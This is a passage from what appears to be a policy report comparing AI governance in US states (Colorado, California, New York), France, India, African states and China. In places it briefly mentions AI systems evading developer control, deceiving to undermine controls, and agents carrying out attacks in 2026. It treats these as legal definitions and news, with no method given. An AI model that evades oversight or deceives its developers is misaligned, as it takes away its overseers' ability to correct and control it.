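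So the review is mostly another way to compete in the AI race. It gives the government early knowledge of a powerful cyber weapon and lets American hospitals and banks repair their systems before an enemy can exploit the flaws. The White House also reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers until Americans had examined them. That fits this reading, because a government concerned only with safety would have reason to want more testers.

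The policy is still a retreat from accelerationism as Andreessen describes it. The government briefly cut off a leading American company's newest models and organised a procedure for examining products before their release, which it would not have done if it saw regulation as the main danger. The race framing supports both fast development at home and controls at the border, so it explains more of this pattern than the Internet Governance Project's view that the administration is simply incoherent, wavering between safety and the race.

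Rivalry with China doesn't explain why the department that barred foreigners from Fable 5 had approved hundreds of thousands of advanced processors for Chinese buyers, including companies now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Commercial interests and access to the president better explain that decision and the delay of the May order. AP notes that Trump also sees the industry as driving the stock market, which gives him a reason unrelated to China to avoid alarming investors.

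Accelerationism passes the first two tests for institutionalisation in a mixed form. Official texts contain many of its claims, usually combined with the race narrative. The repeal of Biden's reporting duty counts as a binding rule, and overriding state AI laws would too if Trump's effort succeeds. Accelerationism also has funded offices to carry it out, but the same offices run the controls. The fourth test can't be applied until there is another president. Nearly all of this policy consists of executive orders, which a successor could cancel as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's. The classified model tests may be more durable, because a president who wanted compulsory review would find much of the technical work already done.

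## Discrimination law and catastrophic-risk law in American states

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the states have written their own. In May 2024 Colorado adopted an act against discrimination by AI systems, the main concern in the critical narrative. That August California's legislature passed a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most capable models, the main concern in the existential-risk narrative. California's governor vetoed the bill, and Colorado replaced its act two years after adopting it, before it had taken effect. Milder versions of both are now law. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

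### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines "algorithmic discrimination" as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on a protected group. Because the definition includes "impact," a company could break the law without intending to, and without giving its system anyone's race or sex. The word "unlawful" limits the definition to discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits.

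Like the EU's AI Act, the law classified systems by their use. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination.

Developers had to tell deployers what kind of data the system was trained on, what its limitations were and how they had tested it for bias. If they learned that it had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and notify people before using it to make decisions about them. Someone who received an unfavourable decision was entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct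 wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act, but he and the industry soon complained that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. Lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and two weeks later the federal government sided with xAI.

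The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups. It also objected that the act's definition of discrimination exempted systems used only to increase diversity by widening a pool of applicants or customers. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, as saying that such laws infect products with "woke DEI ideology". Trump had made the same complaint in his order on federal purchases of language models.

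The dispute involves a real legal difficulty. If an American company corrected a biased hiring tool by reweighting past cases, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, it would be treating records differently by group. But a company cannot find out whether its tool discriminates without comparing groups. No court has decided between these arguments in the Colorado case.

On 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the act. xAI and Colorado's attorney general had jointly requested the order, though Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* presents it in its title as a court blocking enforcement. Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days after the order, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit probably hastened the change more than it caused it, since the replacement followed the recommendations of a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn. Robert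 Rodriguez, the Senate sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored the replacement.

### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must tell people that it uses an automated tool in a consequential decision. If the result is bad for them, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. People can then ask to correct their data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

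The human reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool, look at the underlying evidence, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The Dutch officials who checked flagged families lacked that information. The new law covers any technology that computes an output from personal data, with listed exceptions, so it could apply to a simple automated formula like the one behind Robodebt. But it exempts activities related to fraud prevention, so it might not cover a model like the Dutch one.

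Companies that sell these tools can still be liable under existing discrimination law. Developers and deployers share liability according to their fault, and a contract cannot shift a developer's share to its customer if the customer used the tool as intended. The AI Now Institute feared this kind of shift when it lobbied the European Union in 2023.

Polis called the replacement law a model for the rest of the country in a statement quoted by ColoradoBiz, but the privacy group EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, treats Colorado as a prime example of a worldwide retreat from AI regulation, but adds that some remaining duties may be harder for companies to carry out because they concern individual decisions.

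The most serious loss is that the new law does not require anyone to check whether a tool rejects some groups of people more often than others. A rejected applicant can now get an explanation and a second look, but she has no way of knowing whether the tool rejects people like her more often. The budget also suggests that the legislature had modest ambitions. It gave the state's law department $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the law starts, assuming that the work would take another 0.4 of a full-time employee. A violation can cost up to $20,000, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), but until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix the problem first.

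Even this law may not be enforceable on its start date. The attorney general's department adopted the detailed rules in late November 2026, which gave xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that if xAI does, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the request. Jena Griswold, who was elected attorney general in November, will decide how strictly to enforce the law against companies.

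### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California's SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

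Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. If a violation caused death or serious damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

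Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported California's SB 1047, arguing that AI companies had already promised to test for catastrophic risks and that the law would hold them to it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Other opponents worried about open models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded but might still be liable for what those people do with them.

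Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting or for important decisions. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument against the EU's rules for AI models.

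### The 2025 law

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He had criticised that kind of threshold, but his signing SB 53 suggests it was probably not the main obstacle. SB 53 places a lighter burden on the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold. It requires mostly paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have led to audits and possible liability. SB 53 also contains the transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections recommended by an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto.

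The 2025 law defines catastrophic risk more exactly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
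- evaded the control of its developer or user

The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law no longer requires a shutdown capability or audits, sets no standard of reasonable care, and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

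SB 53 goes further than European law in one respect, because large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law therefore applies before a model goes on sale. But its definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, undermines the developer's controls, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside both categories.

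Several participants changed position after SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and then said only that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53. Meta, an opponent in 2024, called the 2025 law a positive step. Representative Ro Khanna opposed SB 1047 as harmful to small businesses but in 2026 co-sponsored the federal bill to ban superintelligence. Musk's views depended on the kind of law. He supported SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill, in 2024, but his company led the challenge to Colorado's discrimination act.

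### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly narrowed before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after legislators accepted amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The Act has stricter incident-reporting rules than SB 53, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version while asking for a federal law.

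| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Reasonable care against discrimination, yearly assessments | Attorney general | Replaced before it started |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated tool materially influences such a decision | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
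| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits | Attorney general | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | 1 January 2027 |

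Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, an element that California had dropped. California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Rules for auditors matter because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one. The companies that signed the White House Accord also promised outside audits, but a state can punish a company that skips audits required by law.

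### The attempt to override state laws

Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress. Supporters want one national standard instead of many state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

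Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The intervention in Colorado appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under this policy, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

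In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would pre-empt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal measures so far are an order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement, none of which is a statute. The federal threat can still deter a state without a court victory, because the state has to pay for its defence and may lose broadband money in the meantime.

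In Congress the dispute centres on the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect general laws, rules for companies that use AI, or protections for children.

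In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which law is weaker when, for example, one requires faster reports and the other requires more thorough audits. A floor may also do little for companies that want a single rulebook, since stricter state laws would still apply.

Some officials in both parties want states to keep authority over AI. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress in November to handle national and international risks and to let states govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants a similar division of authority but objects to the three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime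 in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a pre-emption law. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than the new Congress, because Democrats won six more governorships in November, bringing their total to 30. Wiblin wants California to act immediately as a stopgap.

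### Which kind of law has lasted

Catastrophic-risk law has so far been more durable than discrimination law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and New York largely copied it, while Colorado's original act never applied to any decision. The comparison somewhat overstates California's success, because Newsom vetoed a stricter version that might have failed after becoming law. Both states replaced a duty of reasonable care with disclosure requirements, though California did so before enactment and Colorado afterward.

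The number of companies affected probably explains much of the difference. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of rich developers, several of which already published safety plans. Colorado's act would have applied to employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals across the state, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies. Colorado's new rules have also drawn complaints from outside the technology industry, with banks joining technology firms in asking the attorney general to reconsider them, according to *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* (Grande, 2026). Discrimination law, unlike a rule on biological weapons, also gave the administration a constitutional argument and a target in its campaign against diversity programmes.

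Congress could remove this advantage. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would restrict states in exactly the areas that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover, but would leave alone rules for companies that only use AI, which include most of what remains of Colorado's law. Older statutes also prohibit discrimination. If Colorado repealed its AI law, a rejected applicant could still sue under the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, whereas California has no earlier statute on frontier models to replace SB 53.

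## France and India as hosts of the AI summits

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 wanted to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. When France hosted the summit in February 2025 and India hosted it in February 2026, the main subjects became investment, access and adoption, which both hosts wanted at home. Each country also founded an institute to test AI, and their ministers announced them a day apart at the end of January 2025.

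### France's AI commission and Mistral

In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed a commission to advise her on AI. The economist Philippe Aghion chaired it with Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of extinction warnings; Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral; and Cédric O, the Mistral adviser who campaigned that autumn against binding EU rules for AI models.

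In its March 2024 report, the commission made 25 recommendations in areas such as training, computing power and data, and put their cost at about €5 billion a year for five years. Its members warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism about AI. They wanted international oversight and proposed a world organisation to evaluate AI systems, but they worried most about the economy. They argued that if France bought all its AI from abroad, it would lose growth and eventually some control over its own affairs. They combined the development framing with a milder race framing, in which the goal is independence instead of dominance. The industry members had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but economists with no stake in an AI company also signed the report.

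Mistral was the obvious company for France to promote. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded it in 2023, and the state investment bank Bpifrance later bought a stake. On the eve of the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. He also chose Bouverot, who had co-written the French case for investment, as his envoy to organise the summit, although the series had begun with a focus on safety.

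### The AI Action Summit

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. As the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the coming years. Most of the money was for data centres, and most of it was to come from private or foreign investors, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian fund manager Brookfield. Macron compared the total, adjusted for the size of the country, with the American Stargate project. France's main attraction for investors was its plentiful nuclear electricity.

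Such an announcement does not oblige anyone to spend the money, and the state's own contribution was far smaller. According to an official report on the national AI strategy published by Vie-publique.fr, the state invested €1.1 billion between 2023 and 2025 in a phase that aimed to spread AI through the economy, and the government launched this phase without first evaluating it.

The summit's final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories pledge to bridge digital divides, speed up progress towards the UN's development goals and make the AI ecosystem more diverse. They want AI to be "safe" and "secure", but list these words with "human-centric" and "ethical". The statement has no equivalent to Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic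 called the summit a missed opportunity for that reason.

The Paris summit's statement was closer to the critical narrative than the Bletchley Declaration was. Its signatories also mentioned market concentration, working conditions and AI's energy use. A group of governments, foundations and companies started a $400 million fund for public-interest AI. These concerns received less money than data centres did, and the statement did not oblige its signatories to do anything.

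### Vance's speech and the two refusals

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the administration's four aims: to keep American AI the world's gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and help workers benefit from its growth.

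The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treats Vance's speech as part of a three-way rift over the technology's future. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a case for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may build and sell a technology without first asking permission. Andreessen holds the same position, but no senior official had stated it so plainly to an international audience. The aim of keeping American technology ahead repeats the race framing.

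Although Macron and Vance disagreed over who should lead in AI and how much regulation it needs, they agreed that countries should build it quickly. Macron defended rules as a way to build trust, but he also promised to simplify them and bring Europe back in line with the rest of the world.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the statement. Business Standard (2025) counts 58 countries among the signatories, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counts 61, and both add the EU and the African Union. China signed. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American government gave no detailed reason, but Trump's officials were removing the words "inclusive" and "sustainable"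 from their own documents. If those words were the reason, the United States wanted the statement to say less about fairness and the climate, while Britain wanted it to say more about danger. Some observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied.

### What INESIA has done

France's institute is the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced it on 31 January 2025 and said she hoped it would help people "use AI in confidence" (Indiplomacy, 2025). A government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents INESIA as the first in Europe, which is correct only if Britain's institute is excluded.

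INESIA is a partnership of four existing bodies: the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a unit that analyses online platforms for regulators. Two government departments steer it, one for national security and one for business. LNE (2025) says it had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in fields such as language, images and robotics.

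A year passed before INESIA published a work programme. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. Some will give tools to the 16 or more French regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act. Others concern detectors for AI-generated content and ways to attack AI products to test their security. The work closest to the existential-risk narrative is on systemic risks and AI agents. INESIA wants to provide a counterweight to developers' analyses, because outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company says about whether its model could help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. LeMagIT points out that the most important deliverables have no public dates.

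In July 2026 France and Germany agreed that their institutes would work together to evaluate advanced models and support the EU's AI Office. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) found no projects or funding in their declaration, and still called INESIA a "future" institute almost 18 months after its launch. That autumn Inria started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluation, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The British institute spends several times that amount every year.

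INESIA also has no right to access models. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, said in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* that nobody can evaluate a model properly if its developer withholds information such as the weights. He hopes French researchers can earn access by developing tests that companies find useful. The EU's AI Office can already demand access by law, so INESIA may matter most for the expertise it supplies to the EU.

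### India's two-week permission rule

India's initial approach was much stricter. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, its IT ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry also told them to prevent bias and threats to election integrity, and to report within 15 days on what they had done.

The advisory's timing suggests that ministers were worried about chatbots' answers on politics. A week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had told a user that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a general election was weeks away. The advisory had no compute threshold and did not mention loss of control. Read literally, it applied to a student's chatbot as much as to GPT-4, so it went further than anything in Biden's order or the EU's AI Act.

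Founders and investors objected immediately to the advisory, which a partner at Andreessen Horowitz called a travesty. Within days the responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it applied to large platforms and not to start-ups. Lawyers doubted whether the ministry had the power to require permission, since it had relied on existing rules for online intermediaries. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models and warn users about them.

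### The IndiaAI Mission, the institute and the guidelines

On 7 March, during this dispute, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth 103.7 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion. Its budget is a good guide to the government's priorities.

| Part of the mission | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | 44% |
| Innovation centre for Indian models | 19% |
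| Finance for start-ups | 19% |
| Skills | 9% |
| Applications | 7% |
| Data sets | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 0.2% |

The safety share came to about $2.5 million. The Indian government buys time on private companies' processors and offers it to users in India at a subsidised price, which fits the development framing.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to the smallest part of the mission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced it on 30 January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies with a small coordinating hub. Its projects include building tools suited to Indian languages and data to reduce bias, protect privacy and detect deepfakes. The institute is not a regulator and was not a founding member of the international network of institutes.

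In November 2025 the ministry published its AI governance guidelines, which a committee under the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran had drafted. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet, since existing law covers much of the harm. It listed loss of control among the risks, along with discrimination and malicious use, and proposed a national database of AI incidents. One of its seven principles was "innovation over restraint", but the committee would still accept restraint when there is a good reason, so the principle is milder than Andreessen's rejection of precaution.

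India makes binding rules about harms it can already observe. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. Critics of the rule worry more about censorship than about any burden on AI, because three hours gives a platform little time to question an order.

### The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

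The label rule took effect during India's summit, which ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. The organisers chose "people, planet and progress" as its themes and assigned one of seven working groups to safe and trusted AI. As in Paris, many of the headlines were about investment. Two Indian conglomerates made large pledges, mainly for data centres and the energy to run them, with Reliance promising about $110 billion and Adani about $100 billion.

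Eighty-eight countries and international organisations supported the New Delhi declaration when India published it. This time the United States and Britain signed, as did China. The signatories endorsed a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of safety tools and a platform for exchanging working applications. All three are voluntary. Several AI companies separately agreed to publish aggregated data on how people use their products and to test models in more languages.

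The declaration in India drew wider support than the one in Paris, but that does not mean countries had come to agree on governance. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI. He could sign the declaration because it did not require any. The language tests may prove more useful than the declaration, since safeguards that developers train mostly in English can fail in Hindi or Tamil.

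### Access, local harms and frontier risk

India's approach rests on an argument that many poorer countries share. Patients without doctors and farmers without advisers lose something every year that useful AI doesn't arrive, while a catastrophe caused by superintelligence may never happen. Existing systems are also already harming people. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that officials in the state of Telangana cancelled the food-ration card of a rickshaw puller's family because a system that compared government records had wrongly matched him with a car owner of a similar name. Countries like India also have little influence over laboratories in California, so money they spend on frontier risk may achieve nothing.

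The critical narrative and the development framing only partly overlap here. The family in Telangana lost its food because the state had adopted an automated system. A duty to check the match before cancelling the card would have helped them, but more access to AI would not. A government can cite "local harms" to counter talk of extinction and still leave those harms largely unregulated.

The other side objects that frontier risks extend beyond the countries where companies build the models. A hospital in India runs much of the same software as one in Ohio. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 to give a handful of organisations time to repair thousands of flaws, as AFP reports in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Countries outside that group had the same flaws but no head start. Two months later the American government barred all foreigners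 from Anthropic's newest models, which suggests that a country's access depends on how other governments judge frontier risk.

The central question is therefore how much influence countries have if they only use AI. India cannot inspect a training run in California, but it is one of ChatGPT's largest markets and could make testing or incident reports a condition of selling there. Its experience in March 2024 shows that such conditions quickly meet resistance if they are vague. India could also spend more on defence against AI-assisted attacks, which needs no permission from a developer and also helps against ordinary criminals.

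### Development and safety in African strategies

African governments' documents show how common India's priorities are. In their July study *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They read each document in full and rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific they were about institutions and enforcement.

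All 14 strategies scored high on development. The safety ratings varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan use "safety" broadly, to cover both proximate risks, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms, and structural ones, such as concentrated power and advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare. When governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant proximate risks. Kenya's strategy, for example, covers job losses, the power of platforms and "data colonialism". African policy therefore includes parts of the critical narrative but very little of the existential-risk narrative.

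Speeches did not always match strategies. Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low on safety. Morocco's statements were the only exception to the pattern of putting development first, scoring high on safety and medium on development. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they do not report checking whether independent readers would give the same scores. They also measured what governments write, and they warn that this may exceed what governments can carry out. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the most engaged countries.

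One explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments postpone until people have electricity and schools. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but reply that disinformation and surveillance are already present, that early infrastructure choices will be hard to reverse, and that large technology firms help decide which issues count as priorities. Their reply is stronger for proximate risks than for structural ones, since no African parliament can control a laboratory abroad. For structural risks, they recommend taking part in international forums, but only one African country belongs to the network of safety institutes. They also cite research finding that tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions.

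### After the incidents of summer 2026

France responded to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents mainly through diplomacy. On 23 September, under France's presidency, the UN Security Council heard the heads of both companies, and the French foreign minister warned of unanticipated abilities in frontier models. Three weeks later Macron devoted a defence council meeting to AI. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that his office ranked AI with space and nuclear power as a strategic matter.

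On 9 November he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers and published the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that evaluations should cover loss of control, which the 2025 Paris statement had left out. Andy Burnham and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting, as did the American treasury secretary, but none of their governments signed.

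In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories say they aim to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", so they treat safety as a condition for adoption, which remains the purpose. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Call has no penalties, and Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed it.

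Macron's language has still changed a good deal since 2023, when his government resisted binding EU rules for these models. In Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he says he is helping to create the beginnings of frontier AI regulation and that AI uses dangerous to children should be banned. At home, the main binding measure is a cyber security bill that would make some 15,000 organisations report incidents within 24 hours. The bill is two years late, and in October the National Assembly took it off the agenda again, the day before it was due to be debated.

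Support for Mistral has grown at the same time. Less than a week after the Call, Macron proposed raising about €50 billion over five years to keep the company at the frontier, with a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). In July the Future of Life Institute had ranked Mistral last of nine developers on managing risk. Mistral replied that the method penalises models that customers can download and adapt, but three Chinese companies that release such models ranked above it. Mistral had not answered the institute's questionnaire, which may have lowered its score.

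India shows no clear sign of a similar change. It did not join the six states behind the Paris Call, although its own guidelines had named loss of control as a risk a year earlier. Since the Call was voluntary and signing it would have required little of India, its absence is weak evidence of how seriously officials take the risk. A larger budget for the IndiaAI Safety Institute would be better evidence that they take it seriously, as would a requirement that companies report incidents to the database that Ravindran's committee proposed.

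## China's account of AI risk and its controls on AI services

China's approach to AI fits none of the three narratives. Its leaders want AI in every part of the economy and are not trying to slow it down, but they control it more tightly than an accelerationist would tolerate. India's government dropped its permission rule for AI models after two weeks, while China has in effect had one since August 2023. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test the chatbot's answers for forbidden content and have the internet regulator put the service on record.

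### Growth and state capacity

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the country's basic position in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). The plan described AI as a new engine of economic growth and a new focus of international competition, combining the development and race framings.

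The planners also expected AI to help the state govern. They wrote that it would let officials notice changes in group psychology early and would play an irreplaceable part in maintaining social stability. A critical scholar would call this surveillance and count it among the harms. The harms the planners listed included lost jobs and invasions of privacy. They wanted China's first AI laws and a system for assessing AI safety by 2025.

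The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields that include science, industry, consumption and government. It contains no programme for building superintelligence. The policy treats AI much as earlier planners treated electricity or the internet, as a technology whose value depends on how many factories, clinics and offices use it.

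### The algorithm registry

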